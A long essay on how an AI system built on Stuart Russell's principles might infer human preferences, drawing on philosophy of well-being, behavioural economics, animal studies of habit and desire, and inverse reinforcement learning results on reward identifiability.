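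The obvious remedy is amnesia, where the viewer lives the first life, forgets it, lives the second, and then gets both sets of memories back. Sobel replies that remembering a life from a very different outlook may be quite unlike living it, so the viewer may still misjudge what she recalls. The process might also drive her mad. And a viewer who has known a superb life might judge an ordinary one so harshly that she thinks her real self would be better off dead. There is also more than one viewer to consult, since Ruth's informed self at thirty may disagree with her informed self at sixty. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) raises a similar worry about aligning an AI system with a snapshot of someone's preferences.

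Rosati argued that the idea of an ideal viewer may not even be coherent. Choosing between licorice and peach ice cream is easy because eating one doesn't give you different tastes from eating the other. But a normal person can appreciate a life of sympathetic attention to others, or one of resolute obtuseness, from the inside only if she is already a certain sort of person. Someone able to appreciate both would have to change character so completely between the two lives that she would have no settled personality with which to prefer one.

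This is the most serious problem for Russell's test, which assumes that a single viewer sees both films and compares them. It does not show that all comparisons of lives are hopeless. In a discussion of Gwern's *Against utilitarianism*, a summary of Sobel's argument, one reader pointed out that he could easily rank a day spent with a good book above a day of beatings by angry baboons. Gwern replies that Sobel demands a judge who never errs, which no ethical system could supply. Norlin thinks Rosati has shown that the ideal viewer is hard to imagine, but not impossible. He suggests that her arguments would not apply to a theory that required only as much information as the person can take in. If these replies are right, a machine could still use the test in clear cases. They help less with the nun and the violinist, where a small error about what each life is like could reverse the answer.

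L. A. Paul, a philosopher at Yale, has argued that such cases are common. In *Précis of "Transformative Experience"* (2019), she defines a transformative experience as one that teaches you something you could not have learned without having it and changes what you most care about. Her examples include becoming a vampire and having a first child. A couple can't decide whether to have a child by comparing what the two lives would be like, because they don't yet know what parenthood will be like for them or what they will care about most once they have a child.

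Some philosophers think Paul exaggerates this ignorance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* reports Elizabeth Harman's argument that raising a much younger sibling gives you at least some evidence of what parenthood is like, and Amy Kind's that someone with a good imagination can extrapolate from babysitting. Paul replied to Harman that someone with enough similar experience may already have been transformed. If Harman and Kind are right, a childless person with good information can learn much of what the films would show. If Paul is right, the films supply the missing knowledge but may also change the viewer, who would then choose with a parent's priorities.

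### Choosing from memory

Russell's viewer also has to remember what she saw. If Ruth has fifty years left, watching films of two complete futures at normal speed would take a century, and she would choose only after that. Even if a machine could remove the wait, she would have to form an overall judgment of each life, and psychologists have found that people do this in strange ways.

Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, asked 32 male students to hold a hand in painfully cold water. In the short trial, the water stayed at 14 °C for 60 seconds. The long trial, done with the other hand, began with the same 60 seconds and continued for another 30 while the water warmed to 15 °C, which was still unpleasant. The experimenters varied the order of the trials. When the students chose which trial to repeat, 22 of the 32 (69 per cent) picked the long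 one, which contained all the pain of the short trial and more. When the researchers repeated the study, 24 of 37 did the same.

Most of the students knew which trial had lasted longer but made little use of this when choosing. They tended to choose the trial they remembered as easier, and their memory depended heavily on how it ended. Among the 21 whose discomfort dropped clearly during the last half-minute of the long trial, 17 chose that trial. The other 11 split almost evenly. Kahneman and colleagues call choosing the long trial a mistake. They believe that a student offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would have taken it, but they did not test this. If they are right, the same student would choose more pain from memory and less pain in the moment, and a machine built to serve his choices would need a rule for which one to follow.

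People remember actual films in a similar way. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) showed people short, plotless clips, from penguins at play to an amputation. The clips came in two versions, one three times as long as the other. Viewers' overall ratings reflected the most intense moment and the final one, and length had no independent effect.

The experiments closest to Russell's test are in *End Effects of Rated Life Quality* (Diener, Wirtz and Oishi, 2001). In three studies, people read short biographies and rated how desirable each whole life was. One biography described a woman called Jen, who was extremely happy until she died suddenly and painlessly in a car accident, at either 30 or 60. Doubling the length of her happy life made no real difference to the ratings. Readers rated her life as less desirable when it included five extra years that were pleasant, but less so than before. Extra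 years that were bad, but less bad than the earlier ones, made a terrible life seem more desirable.

A machine that took these ratings as its target would choose for Jen to die at 60 rather than live to 65, although Jen would surely accept the five extra pleasant years if someone offered them to her at 60. The readers were rating a stranger's life from a paragraph, so their ratings are weaker evidence than choices between their own futures would be. The pattern also need not be a mistake, since some people care about the shape of a life as well as the sum of its moments, and may reasonably think it better for a life to end at its best. Nobody has a comparable reason to want an extra half minute of cold water. A machine could not determine from the ratings alone whether they reflect a considered view about lives or the quirk of memory that misled the students.

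The film can be set to end at different points. Russell's complete futures continue after the viewer's death, and *Posthumous events affect rated quality and happiness of lives* found that events after a person's death can change how people rate that person's life.

### Counting only stable choices

One reply is to count a choice only if the person would make it in every reasonable condition. The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed such a rule in 2009. *Time will tell* (2018) describes it as requiring a person's choices to agree across menus or ways of presenting the options. If Ruth would take the job when informed but refuse it when tired, the machine records no preference.

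Counting only preferences that hold under every condition means giving up completeness, one of the four axioms behind the utility function. Suppose Ruth ranks three futures A, B, C in ordinary life, B, A, C when informed, and A, C, B after the films. The three orders agree only that A is better than C. The machine can safely avoid C when A is available, but it can't rank B against either. Adding conditions would reduce the agreement further, and if her drunken choices counted too, she might have hardly any preferences left. So somebody still has to decide which conditions are reasonable. A stable preference can also be mistaken. If people neglect duration however an experimenter asks them, the rule will count that neglect as part of what they want.

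*Time will tell* uses response times to recover more about people's preferences. People tend to decide faster when their preference is stronger, so response times contain information that the choices leave out. If someone is more likely to choose X than Y at every response time, the method lets us infer that she prefers X. It might even show which presentation brings her choices closer to her true preferences. But if some presentations reveal a preference better than others, the preference is something more than the choices themselves, so a defender of the constitutive reading would need another account of what the method finds.

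### Staying uncertain about the conditions

The other reply fits Russell's second principle. The machine could treat the right conditions as one more thing it does not know, and give each candidate a probability. Suppose it gives 0.6 to Ruth's informed choice and 0.4 to her ordinary one. By her informed choices, going abroad is better than staying by 1 unit. By her ordinary choices, it is worse by 2. The expected gain from going is

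0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2,

so the machine advises her to stay. But a utility scale has no natural unit. If we halve all the numbers for her ordinary choices, every one of those choices remains the same, and the sum becomes 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2. Now the machine advises her to go. Her choices within each condition can't settle which scale to use, so the designer has to bring in a further rule for comparing them.

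The LessWrong essay discusses an alternative based on an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The machine would simulate many versions of Ruth, informed in different ways and at different ages, and let them vote and trade. In this parliament, no single viewer has to appreciate every life, and Sobel's many voices become members with votes. But no member will have lived all the lives under discussion, and if most ways of informing Ruth would drive her mad, random selection could fill the parliament with mad versions of her. Someone must also choose the members and the voting rules.

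The essay defends the parliament as a way for an AI system to learn what Ruth values, not as a definition of value. This makes an occasional wrong answer tolerable, but it also assumes that what Ruth values doesn't depend on the parliament's answers. The discussion of *Against utilitarianism* includes a comparison by the philosopher David Enoch that illustrates this. We keep a watch's battery charged because we want the watch to show the right time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be correct, and we would have no such reason to care about the battery.

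On the evidential reading, Ruth's choices indicate her preference as a clock indicates the time, so the builder can compare sleep, facts and films by how well they help her choices reveal it. Someone who identifies the preference with a choice needs another reason to favour one condition. The builder might let Ruth decide which of her choices should count, but she would make that decision under some condition too, and might decide differently after a bad week.

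## Deciding whether to serve the choice or the evaluation behind it

Economists have argued for decades about what the preferences in their theories are. Behaviourists say a preference is just a pattern of choice, which matches the constitutive reading of Russell. Mentalists say it is a state of mind that leads to choices, which is closer to the evidential reading. A machine's builder can take many of the arguments they need from this debate, but economists mostly want to predict what people will do, while the builder has to decide what to do for them.

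### Mindless economics and its critics

Gul and Pesendorfer (2005) defended a radical behaviourism in *The Case for Mindless Economics*. Dietrich and List (2016) find three claims in this position in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*. The first is that only people's choices count as evidence for or against an economic theory. The second is that a theory has no content beyond the choices it implies, so two theories that imply the same choices are the same theory. The third is that a theory should represent choices, ideally as the maximisation of something.

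The blog post *"The Case For Mindless Economics", 10 years on* (2015) quotes the original paper's argument that a new theory based on brain scans either predicts new choices, in which case economists can test it by watching choices, or adds nothing.

Dietrich and List reply that the evidence for a theory can differ from its subject. Archaeologists dig up pots and pans, but their theories are about how people lived. Dietrich and List also see no reason for economists to refuse other evidence, such as what people say, when other sciences keep finding new things to observe. The economist Schipper adds that even standard economics fails the behaviourist test, because it has content that no general choice procedure could reveal.

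I do not expect a builder to settle this dispute about economics, and the builder does not have to. Two theories that predict the same purchases are equally useful to a shop. But a machine also brings about outcomes that nobody picked, and for those outcomes it matters why people choose as they do.

The best-known mentalist account is the philosopher Daniel Hausman's, on which preferences are total comparative evaluations. If Ruth ranks two jobs by salary alone, her ranking is partial. Her total ranking also reflects her friends, her fear of flying, a promise to her mother and anything else that bears on her choice. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, points out that on this account nobody chooses against their preferences, because whatever moved them was already part of the ranking.

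Under Hausman's mentalism, the man who stays in his home town out of fear, against his own judgement, still prefers to stay. His fear affects his choice, so it belongs in his total ranking. A builder who wants to serve the man's judgement therefore needs a narrower kind of evaluation than Hausman's.

### Choices made on false beliefs

Hausman's standard example against behaviourism is Romeo, who finds Juliet drugged, takes her for dead and poisons himself. He chose death when he could have had a life with Juliet, but it would be absurd to say that he preferred death. Guala's *Preferences* gives a more everyday example. Tony and Vincent both eat at Pizza Bella Napoli, Vincent because he likes it best and Tony because he believes Pizza Vesuvio, which he prefers, is closed. A machine that booked next week's dinner from this one choice would wrongly treat Bella Napoli as Tony's favourite.

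Behaviourists could add a person's beliefs to the conditions under which a choice reveals a preference. Guala thinks this is good science but defeats their purpose, which was to do without states of mind. They also can't infer the beliefs from behaviour unless they already know the preferences.

Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts some of this. She allows beliefs into the description of the options but still treats preference as behavioural. On Beck's account of her proposal, the description must fit what the person believes about the options and include any feature the person perceives whose presence or absence would change the choice. Under such a description, Romeo chose death over a life without Juliet, and Sam, who ate a spoonful of wasabi thinking it was avocado cream, chose avocado cream.

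Beck objects that this reintroduces motives under another name. The features that change someone's choice are the ones she cares about, so an observer who looks for them is finding out what she cares about. Beck seems right about what the observer has to learn, but Thoma could still answer that a list of the features that affect choices is a list of facts about choices.

The argument from belief barely weakens Russell's own test, because Romeo would see in the film that Juliet wakes up. It matters much more for a machine that has to learn from what people do when they haven't seen any such films.

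### Causes and causal bases

If Alice's preference for lemonade is just her choosing lemonade, it can't be the reason she chose it. Guala (2012) concludes in *Are preferences for real?* that behaviourists must deny that preferences help cause actions. Vredenburgh (2020) rejects the view of explanation behind this objection in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*. She thinks a behaviourist can explain choices by unifying many of them under one pattern.

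Thoma also argues against the mentalists with the example of a woman who drinks coffee because she likes the taste, but drinks tea before important meetings to keep calm. Decision theory requires her to have preferences over options as detailed as "coffee on a day with no important meeting". Thoma doubts that people form such detailed attitudes. The woman likes coffee, and on some mornings she also wants to stay calm.

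This objection is much stronger for complete futures, since nobody has a finished evaluation of two whole lives. Beck answers that the preference could be the entire process that produces a person's choices, most of it unconscious, including the part that only a meeting would set off. Pollock's compact table of values would be a process of this kind. If that is right, a builder who aims at evaluations will usually serve one that the person *would* form, which is as hypothetical as the choice she would make.

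Guala rejects both camps. He thinks preferences are dispositions that depend on beliefs and can have many different causes, and he compares the concept to force in physics or fitness in biology. One of his examples is the preference cycle, which can arise in a person or in a committee. Three committee members might rank three plans A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. The committee then prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by two votes to one. The diner's cycle among three pizzas had a different cause, since it involved no voting.

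Guala's view suits an economist who wants a single theory for shoppers and committees. But under it, two people have the same preference if one stays in her home town because she loves it and the other stays in his because he is afraid to leave. Someone building a machine still has to decide whether it should treat these two people alike.

### Manners and duty

Amartya Sen argued in 1977 that people sometimes act from commitment, and that this breaks the link between what they choose and what is good for them. He distinguished commitment from sympathy, which is helping someone whose suffering makes you feel worse. You act from commitment when their suffering doesn't make you feel worse, but you think it is wrong and are ready to do something about it.

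Sen tells a story about two boys, here called Adam and Ben, who find a large apple and a small one. Adam politely tells Ben to choose, and Ben takes the large one. When Adam protests, Ben asks which one Adam would have taken. Adam says he would have taken the small one. Ben replies that Adam has no reason to complain, since that's the one he got.

A machine that served dispositions to choose would follow Ben's reasoning and hand Adam the small apple, because it would predict that Adam would take that one. Sen thinks Adam's annoyance shows that his choice would have come from commitment. If Adam would have taken the small apple because Ben's enjoyment pleased him, he would have been content to get it.

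A behaviourist can answer that taking the large apple and being given it are different options, because only taking it is greedy. Adam would probably pick a film in which somebody hands him the large apple, as long as picking the film didn't also feel greedy. This preserves the idea that his preference is a disposition to choose, but the machine can describe the options correctly only if it has already identified manners as a reason for his choice.

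Other commitments still guide the choice under this redescription. Someone who gives money to famine relief out of duty would also pick the film in which the money arrives. It would be strange for a machine to help her by keeping her money because giving it away does her no good. Hausman's total ranking fits her case better than a ranking of her own interests would, and Russell too wants to include what people want for others. Sen's argument therefore works against equating choice with self-interest but is weaker against equating it with preference.

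### Equal or impossible to compare

Nadia has offers from a law school and a conservatoire, and she can't say that either is better. She might be indifferent, or the two lives might be incomparable, so that neither is better and they aren't equally good. The philosopher Joseph Raz described a way to tell in 1986. Improve one option slightly, say by adding £500 to the conservatoire's offer. If she was indifferent, the improvement should decide the matter:

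music ~ law, and music + £500 ≻ music, so music + £500 ≻ law.

Here ~ stands for indifference and ≻ for "is better than". If each career is worth 10 to Nadia and the £500 adds 0.1, music is now better by 10.1 to 10. But the £500 doesn't help her decide, so the careers were not equal. They may be incomparable, or she may have a ranking that she hasn't worked out yet.

One choice can't show whether she is indifferent or undecided. She has to enrol somewhere, and she might toss a coin in either case. Kfir Eliaz and Efe Ok showed in 2006 that choices from many menus can separate indifference from indecision, at least in theory. In practice people choose erratically, so someone who was indifferent might take the improved option only 55 times in 100. Telling that from 50 in 100 takes several hundred choices, far more than anyone makes about a career.

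The difference matters when a machine acts for Nadia. Suppose it treats "no preference" as permission to swap. It starts with music plus £500 and swaps it for law, because she doesn't prefer either. Then it swaps law for music without the £500, for the same reason. She has lost £500, though neither swap went against her preferences. If she had been indifferent between law and music without the £500, the first swap would have counted as a loss.

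Russell's test doesn't let Nadia give her actual answer. A machine designed to serve her evaluation could at least record that she has none for this pair of futures and leave the decision to her.

### The addict and his wishes

In a 1971 article on free will, Harry Frankfurt described an addict who hates his addiction. He wants the drug and also wants to stay off it. He has a desire about these desires too: he wants the second one to determine what he does, but the craving is stronger and he takes the drug. Frankfurt also described a willing addict, who takes the same drug and wouldn't change his craving if he could.

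The willing addict and the unwilling addict both take the drug whenever someone offers it. A machine that served their choices would supply both men, while one that served their evaluations would keep supplying the willing addict and help the unwilling one stop. Serving people's evaluations is therefore not simply a licence to improve them.

Russell's films may also distinguish the men. Shown two complete futures, the unwilling addict could well choose the sober one. His disposition to choose between whole lives would then agree with his evaluation, and only his disposition to choose on a given night would conflict with it. But if the film amounts to a virtual experience, it would include the experience of the drug, and his craving might decide that choice too.

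It is also unclear which evaluation should count. Hausman treats the craving as one more influence on a person's total ranking, so on his account the unwilling addict prefers the drug. Frankfurt would side with the addict's desire about his desires. Gary Watson objected in 1975 that this is just another desire, and that ranking it above the others needs a reason. He proposed using the person's values instead, meaning what the addict thinks worth having when he considers it calmly. That seems to me the most natural reading of "the evaluation behind the choice", though in this case the choice comes from the craving rather than from the addict's values.

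### Radio Man and the Weather Watchers

Warren Quinn imagined a man who switches on any radio within reach, though he gets no pleasure from it and isn't doing it to hear music (as described in Lauria and Deonna's 2017 introduction to *The Nature of Desire*). The man has a disposition that resembles choice, but no evaluation behind it. Quinn's intuition is that he doesn't want the radios on, since he sees no good in it.

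If the disposition is the preference, a helpful machine should keep Radio Man supplied with radios that are switched off. A defender of Russell's test can reply that it concerns whole futures, not reflexes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) illustrates the same problem with a woman who stutters. The crudest version of the theory that desires are dispositions to act implies that she wants to stutter. On a better version, she wants to stutter only if she would do whatever she believed would make her stutter, and she wouldn't.

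Suppose Radio Man would cross town to reach a radio and would pick whichever film has more radios playing, while still seeing nothing good in it. On the constitutive reading, he prefers the futures with more radios playing. I find that hard to accept, though it is also hard to believe that someone could go to so much trouble for something and see nothing good in it.

Galen Strawson's Weather Watchers are the opposite case. They are rooted to the ground and care intensely about the weather, hoping for sun and dismayed by rain, but they cannot act and have no disposition to try. Some people with severe neurological injuries may be in a similar position.

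Russell suspects that a preference with no effect on any actual or hypothetical choice would be meaningless. Whether the Weather Watchers' hope for sun passes this test depends on which hypothetical choices he allows. If we may imagine them with arms and a switch that controls the clouds, they would choose sun, and their hope passes. But then the test describes what different creatures would do, much as the device in the last section made the dead wire live. If we may imagine only what they could do as they are, their hope affects no choice. Russell would then have to say they have no preference about the weather, even while they are miserable in the rain.

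Defenders of action-based theories can call such hopes mere wishes rather than desires. That may be a fair distinction, but it gives a machine no reason to ignore them. If the machine could move the clouds without making anyone else worse off, it should surely do so. The safest version of Russell's claim is the weak one, that a preference must be able to guide a choice in a creature that has choices to make.

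### Dispositions to feel and think

In *Why I Evince No Worry about Super-Spartans* (2017), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel thinks the Weather Watchers need not be a problem for people who explain states of mind by dispositions, though they look like one. The paper responds to a related case from Hilary Putnam about people who feel pain but have trained themselves never to show it or even mention it.

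Schwitzgebel replies that dispositions appear only when nothing interferes, just as a fragile glass may not break while it is in its packing. He counts tendencies to think and experience certain things among the relevant dispositions, along with tendencies to behave. Someone who believes there is beer in the fridge is disposed to go there for one, and to be surprised to find none. He applies this account to belief and other attitudes, though not to pain.

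On this broader view, preferring sun to rain means tending to be glad when the sun comes out, to think of rain as a pity, and to choose sun given the chance. The Weather Watchers have most of these dispositions, while Radio Man has only the disposition to choose. So a builder can accept that preferences are dispositions and still deny that they are dispositions *to choose*.

This is the best available repair of the constitutive reading, but it changes what the machine has to serve. When a person's dispositions disagree, as the unwilling addict's do, there may be no single answer to what that person prefers. The repair also relies on a clause about normal conditions. When a reader asked Schwitzgebel how to tell an exception from a counterexample, Schwitzgebel answered that it depends on what a model is useful for. A builder would want a more definite test for deciding whether Ruth's tiredness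 is interference.

### Habit, wanting and liking

Radio Man is fictional, but experimenters have produced similar behavior in rats. In a study Christopher Adams published in 1982, hungry rats pressed a lever for sugar pellets, some until they had earned 100 and others until they had earned 500. Adams then made the pellets repellent to some of the rats in each group by following the pellets with an injection that caused nausea. When he gave the rats the lever again, it produced no pellets, so they had nothing new to learn from. Among the rats with the shorter training, those made averse to the pellets pressed less than those whose pellets had stayed good. Among the rats with the longer training, they pressed no less, even though they no longer wanted the pellets.

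Psychologists call the second pattern a habit. The sight of the lever triggers the pressing, regardless of the pellet's current value. In 2009, Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported a similar effect in people. Volunteers who had practised for three days kept pressing a button for a snack they had just eaten their fill of, while those with one day's practice cut back. The human finding is less secure, because Sanne de Wit and colleagues failed to produce habits through long training in five experiments published in 2018.

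A behaviourist can fairly point out that refusing the pellets was also behaviour, and that it revealed the change in value. The experiments show that two kinds of behaviour can conflict and that pressing the lever was the worse guide to what the rats valued, but they don't show that the evaluation is something beyond all behaviour.

Kent Berridge's experiments separate two processes that most people would group together as "desire". He and Terry Robinson destroyed nearly all the dopamine in the reward systems of rats. The animals stopped seeking food and would have starved without tube feeding. But when sugar reached their tongues, they still licked their lips, as rats do when they enjoy a taste. Berridge concludes that dopamine drives "wanting", the pull towards a reward, and that "liking" depends on something else.

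Wanting can also appear without any experience of liking. In 2013 Mike Robinson and Berridge taught rats that a lever signalled a squirt of disgustingly salty water, and the rats learned to avoid the lever. The experimenters then used drugs to make the rats severely short of salt for the first time. When the lever next appeared, the rats rushed to it and nibbled it, although the salt had tasted horrible every time they had tried it.

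In Berridge and Terry Robinson's account of addiction, drugs make the wanting system more sensitive, so an addict can crave a drug more and more without enjoying it more. If they are right, the unwilling addict's choices reflect neither his pleasure nor his judgement, and a machine that served those choices would serve his craving.

The evidence from rats doesn't show which evaluation to serve instead. A rat licking its lips is reacting to a taste rather than evaluating its whole life, and people often value things they don't enjoy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that rats seem to have desires without representing anything as good.

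### Which to serve

Evaluations can be inconsistent, just as choices can. Steven Byrnes, who writes about how brains assign value, gives an example in *Valence & Normativity*. Going to the gym appeals to him when he thinks of it as keeping a New Year's resolution, and repels him when he thinks of it as going somewhere loud, cold and smelly. On his model, thinking it over only produces more thoughts, each with its own snap assessment. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* argues against the related assumption that context changes people's choices only by causing errors in reasoning. Someone building an AI system may therefore not find a consistent set of values behind a person's inconsistent choices.

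Even so, the builder has better reason to aim at the evaluation. When the two agree, aiming at the evaluation loses nothing. When they differ because of a compulsion, a craving or a habit, there is little reason to serve the choice except that the person would make it. That can be a good reason not to *stop* him, but it is a poor reason to help him. A machine can leave the frightened man free to stay at home without arranging his life so that he never has to think about leaving. This conclusion depends on the machine being able to recognize such cases, and a machine that acts as if it can when it can't is more dangerous than one that follows orders.

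The table shows what a machine would do under each target. "Choice" means what the person would pick in the situation described, without watching any films. "Evaluation" means what the person judges or feels to be better.

| Case | Machine that serves the choice | Machine that serves the evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Romeo, who thinks Juliet is dead | Lets him have the poison, unless it takes account of his belief | Tells him she is alive |
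| Adam, too polite to take the large apple | Gives him the small one | Gives him the large one, if that is fair to Ben |
| Nadia, torn between law and music | Treats whichever she picks as at least as good | Leaves the decision to her and avoids swaps that could cost her |
| Unwilling addict | Supplies the drug | Helps him stay off it |
| Willing addict | Supplies the drug | Supplies the drug, unless he values something else more |
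| Radio Man | Keeps him supplied with radios | Ignores the radios, or helps him stop |
| Weather Watchers | Does nothing for them | Brings the sun out if it can |
| Snacker pressing a button from habit | Keeps the snacks coming | Stops once he has had enough |

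## Inferring preferences from behaviour

Nobody can directly observe an evaluation or a choice between two complete futures, so a machine meant to serve either has to infer it from people's everyday behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning is the main technical method for this. It has three steps, and most of the problems arise in the second.

### From actions to rewards

The machine first observes a person and records what they do in each situation, a pattern called their policy. It then assumes a behavioural model, which is an account of how a person's rewards lead to their actions. Finally, it searches for rewards that would produce the observed policy if the model were right.

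Suppose Omar takes a direct train to work, although a route with several changes is slightly faster if he makes every connection. If a machine assumes that he always does what is best for him, it will conclude that he dislikes changing trains or doesn't care much about speed. If it assumes that people avoid plans in which a small mistake has bad consequences, it can conclude that he would like to arrive earlier but doesn't trust himself to make the connections. A machine that could guarantee the connections should leave him on the direct train if the first conclusion is right, and move him to the faster route if the second is right.

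The train routes example comes from Skalse and Abate (2024), *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They point out that the standard for judging the method depends on its use. A robot that only has to copy an expert driver can use the wrong rewards if they produce the right driving, but a machine that serves Omar needs his real rewards, because it will do things for him that he has never done himself.

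### Noisy choice

People don't always pick what they like best, so most methods allow for random slips. The usual formula makes the probability of a choice c proportional to an exponential:

P(c) ∝ exp(βU(c))

U(c) is the expected utility of choice c, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 he chooses at random, and as β grows he comes closer to always choosing the best option.

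Omar's canteen offers fries or salad, and he takes fries three times in four. The odds are therefore 3 to 1, and the formula gives

exp(β × [U(fries) − U(salad)]) = 3, so β × [U(fries) − U(salad)] = ln 3 ≈ 1.1.

If β is 1, fries are better for him by 1.1. The prediction is the same if β is 2 and fries are better by 0.55, or if β is −1 and *salad* is better by 1.1, in which case Omar tends to pick what he likes less. Watching him choose lunch for another ten years would give a more exact figure than three in four, but it would not help the machine choose between these explanations.

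Doubling β is harmless if Omar is equally reliable in everything he does, because a utility scale has no natural unit. But suppose he also clicks on flats near the park, rather than near the station, three times in four. A machine that uses the same β for all his choices will infer that the location of his home matters to him as much as his lunch. If flats are harder to compare, and his β for them is only a tenth as large, the location matters ten times as much as lunch.

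The formula's predictions also depend on how the machine counts options. If the canteen opens a second counter with identical fries and the machine counts them as a separate option, each fries option gets a weight of 3 and the salad a weight of 1. The predicted chance that Omar eats fries rises from 75 to 86 per cent, though nothing he cares about has changed.

A more serious limitation is that the formula treats all mistakes as random. When actions have later consequences, U becomes the total reward Omar can expect if he takes this action and then acts perfectly. The model therefore describes someone who foresees everything but sometimes chooses the wrong action at random. It doesn't fit Lee Sedol, who made his losing move because he couldn't see far enough ahead.

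Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulate a walker on a grid with one reward at the top and one at the bottom. The walker looks at most four steps ahead, sees only the bottom reward and heads for it. A machine that assumes noisy choice infers that the bottom reward can't be much smaller than the top one, even though the walker never saw the top one. Across their simulations, using the wrong model of the walker's irrationality harmed the inference far more than the irrationality itself did. Some kinds of irrationality even made the rewards easier to infer, as long as the machine had the correct model of it.

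### Rewards that fit equally well

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formally introduced the inverse problem in 2000 and recognised at once that it has too many solutions. If every action brings the same reward, whatever a person does is optimal, so a reward of zero for everything fits any possible behaviour. Researchers call such solutions degenerate because they fit the data but give no information about the person's preferences.

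To rule out the zero solution, Ng and Russell looked for the rewards under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This also assumes that people's choices are clearly better for them than the alternatives, not just slightly better. The noisy-choice model rules out the zero solution too, because in that model someone with no preferences would take fries and salad equally often. But it assumes that regularities in behaviour come from preferences.

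Other ambiguities survive both remedies. Say Omar usually takes a bus that is late half the time, when he could walk, and that walking is worth 0 to him. Perhaps a punctual bus is worth 3 and a late one −1, for an average of 1. Or perhaps the bus is worth 1 whether or not it is late. Both explanations predict exactly the same behaviour. Now the machine finds Omar a home in a city where nine buses in ten are late. By the first explanation, the bus is now worth

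0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.6,

and he should walk. By the second, it is still worth 1.

Skalse and Abate prove that this is a general pattern. Under the standard behavioural models, the ambiguity does no harm while the machine uses the rewards in the environment where it learned them, but the rewards are not guaranteed to carry over to a new one. This is a serious restriction for Russell's purposes, because a machine that chooses between futures will often be choosing between environments. Watching Omar in several cities would narrow the possibilities, but this assumes that he wants the same things in each city, which may not be true if moving changes him.

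### Telling goals from mistakes

So far we have assumed that the machine knows how Omar makes his choices. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what it could learn if it had to infer both his goals and how he pursues them.

They split a person into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns rewards into behaviour and contains all of the person's biases. The person's policy is p(R). They then assume the machine already has the whole policy, meaning what the person would do in every situation in the machine's model, so further observation would add nothing.

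This still rules out no reward function. For any reward function R, there is a planner that ignores R and produces the observed behaviour. The machine therefore can't protect itself by acting cautiously, because whatever it does, some reward function consistent with the evidence would make its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

Scientists often deal with this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the rewards together. Applied to Lee Sedol's match, these are some of the explanations that fit every move he made:

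- He wanted to win, but he couldn't see far enough ahead.
- He wanted nothing, and would have played these moves whatever he wanted.
- He wanted to play exactly these moves, and did so flawlessly.
- He wanted to avoid exactly these moves, and always did what he wanted least.
- He wanted to lose, and was as bad at losing as everyone thinks he was good at winning.

A program for the sensible explanation has to describe both his goal and the exact pattern of his errors. A program for the explanation that he wanted nothing, or wanted exactly these moves, needs little more than a description of the moves. The explanation that he wanted to lose is almost exactly as simple as the sensible one, because adding two minus signs turns one into the other. Preferring simpler explanations therefore can't distinguish a person's goals from their opposites, and probably favours explanations that nobody would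 believe.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove the result about minus signs, assuming a reasonable programming language. Their claim that the sensible explanation is more complex than the silly ones is a plausible conjecture. They mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, more so for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's mistakes would have to include the size of each such effect. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, and the same person's judgement can change with the order of the questions.

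People nevertheless interpret one another's behaviour all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what mistakes they are likely to make. They call these "normative assumptions" and argue that a machine can't derive them from observation alone.

On the constitutive reading, a preference just is what someone would choose after watching the two films, so a machine that knew everything a person would choose could look up the answer without separating goals from mistakes. This relies on an assumption that the designer has to supply because the data don't, namely that this particular choice contains no mistake or that a mistake there wouldn't matter. The readers who thought Jen's life better without five pleasant years give some reason to doubt that the choice contains no mistake.

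Evidence about how a person's brain reaches decisions may help us infer her preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player with a very strong hand who calls her opponent's bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his confident manner that his hand is even stronger. The two goals are opposites, but she calls in both cases. If we could see that her decision procedure used only the cards, or only his manner, we could tell which goal she had. But we would first have to recognise which process in her brain represents the chance of winning, which is also a hard problem.

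*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* favours the assumption that people make the errors we would expect from a mind making good use of limited time and memory. Such a person wouldn't reliably achieve the opposite of her goals, so the assumption rules out the explanation that she wants the opposite of what she seems to want and consistently acts against it. The assumption fits Lee Sedol's mistakes well, but it fits the unwilling addict less well, since nothing suggests that he takes the drug to save mental effort.

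### When the model is slightly wrong

No model of human choice will ever be perfect, so it matters how easily small errors in the model lead to large errors about what people want. Two groups of researchers have reached very different conclusions about this.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are optimistic overall. They first prove that a tiny error in the model can produce an enormous error in the inferred rewards. But their proof needs a person whose behaviour deviates from the model at exactly the actions the machine happens to observe, and they think this is unlikely in practice. Under a further assumption, they prove a reassuring limit:

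expected squared error in the rewards ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model

The error in the model is how badly its predictions fit the person's actual choices. The constant c is larger when behaviour depends more sharply on the rewards. The extra assumption is roughly that making an option more rewarding never makes the person less likely to choose it. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, better chocolate won't make him choose vanilla. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem in which this assumption fails.

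They also tested the idea on ten people who played Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players didn't allow properly for gravity and often crashed before moving far enough sideways. The machine had to infer from their flying where the pad was. It began with a model of a near-perfect pilot, and the researchers gradually mixed in a model trained on the real players. As the model became more accurate, so did the inferred position of the pad, and no small error in the model caused a disastrous error about the goal.

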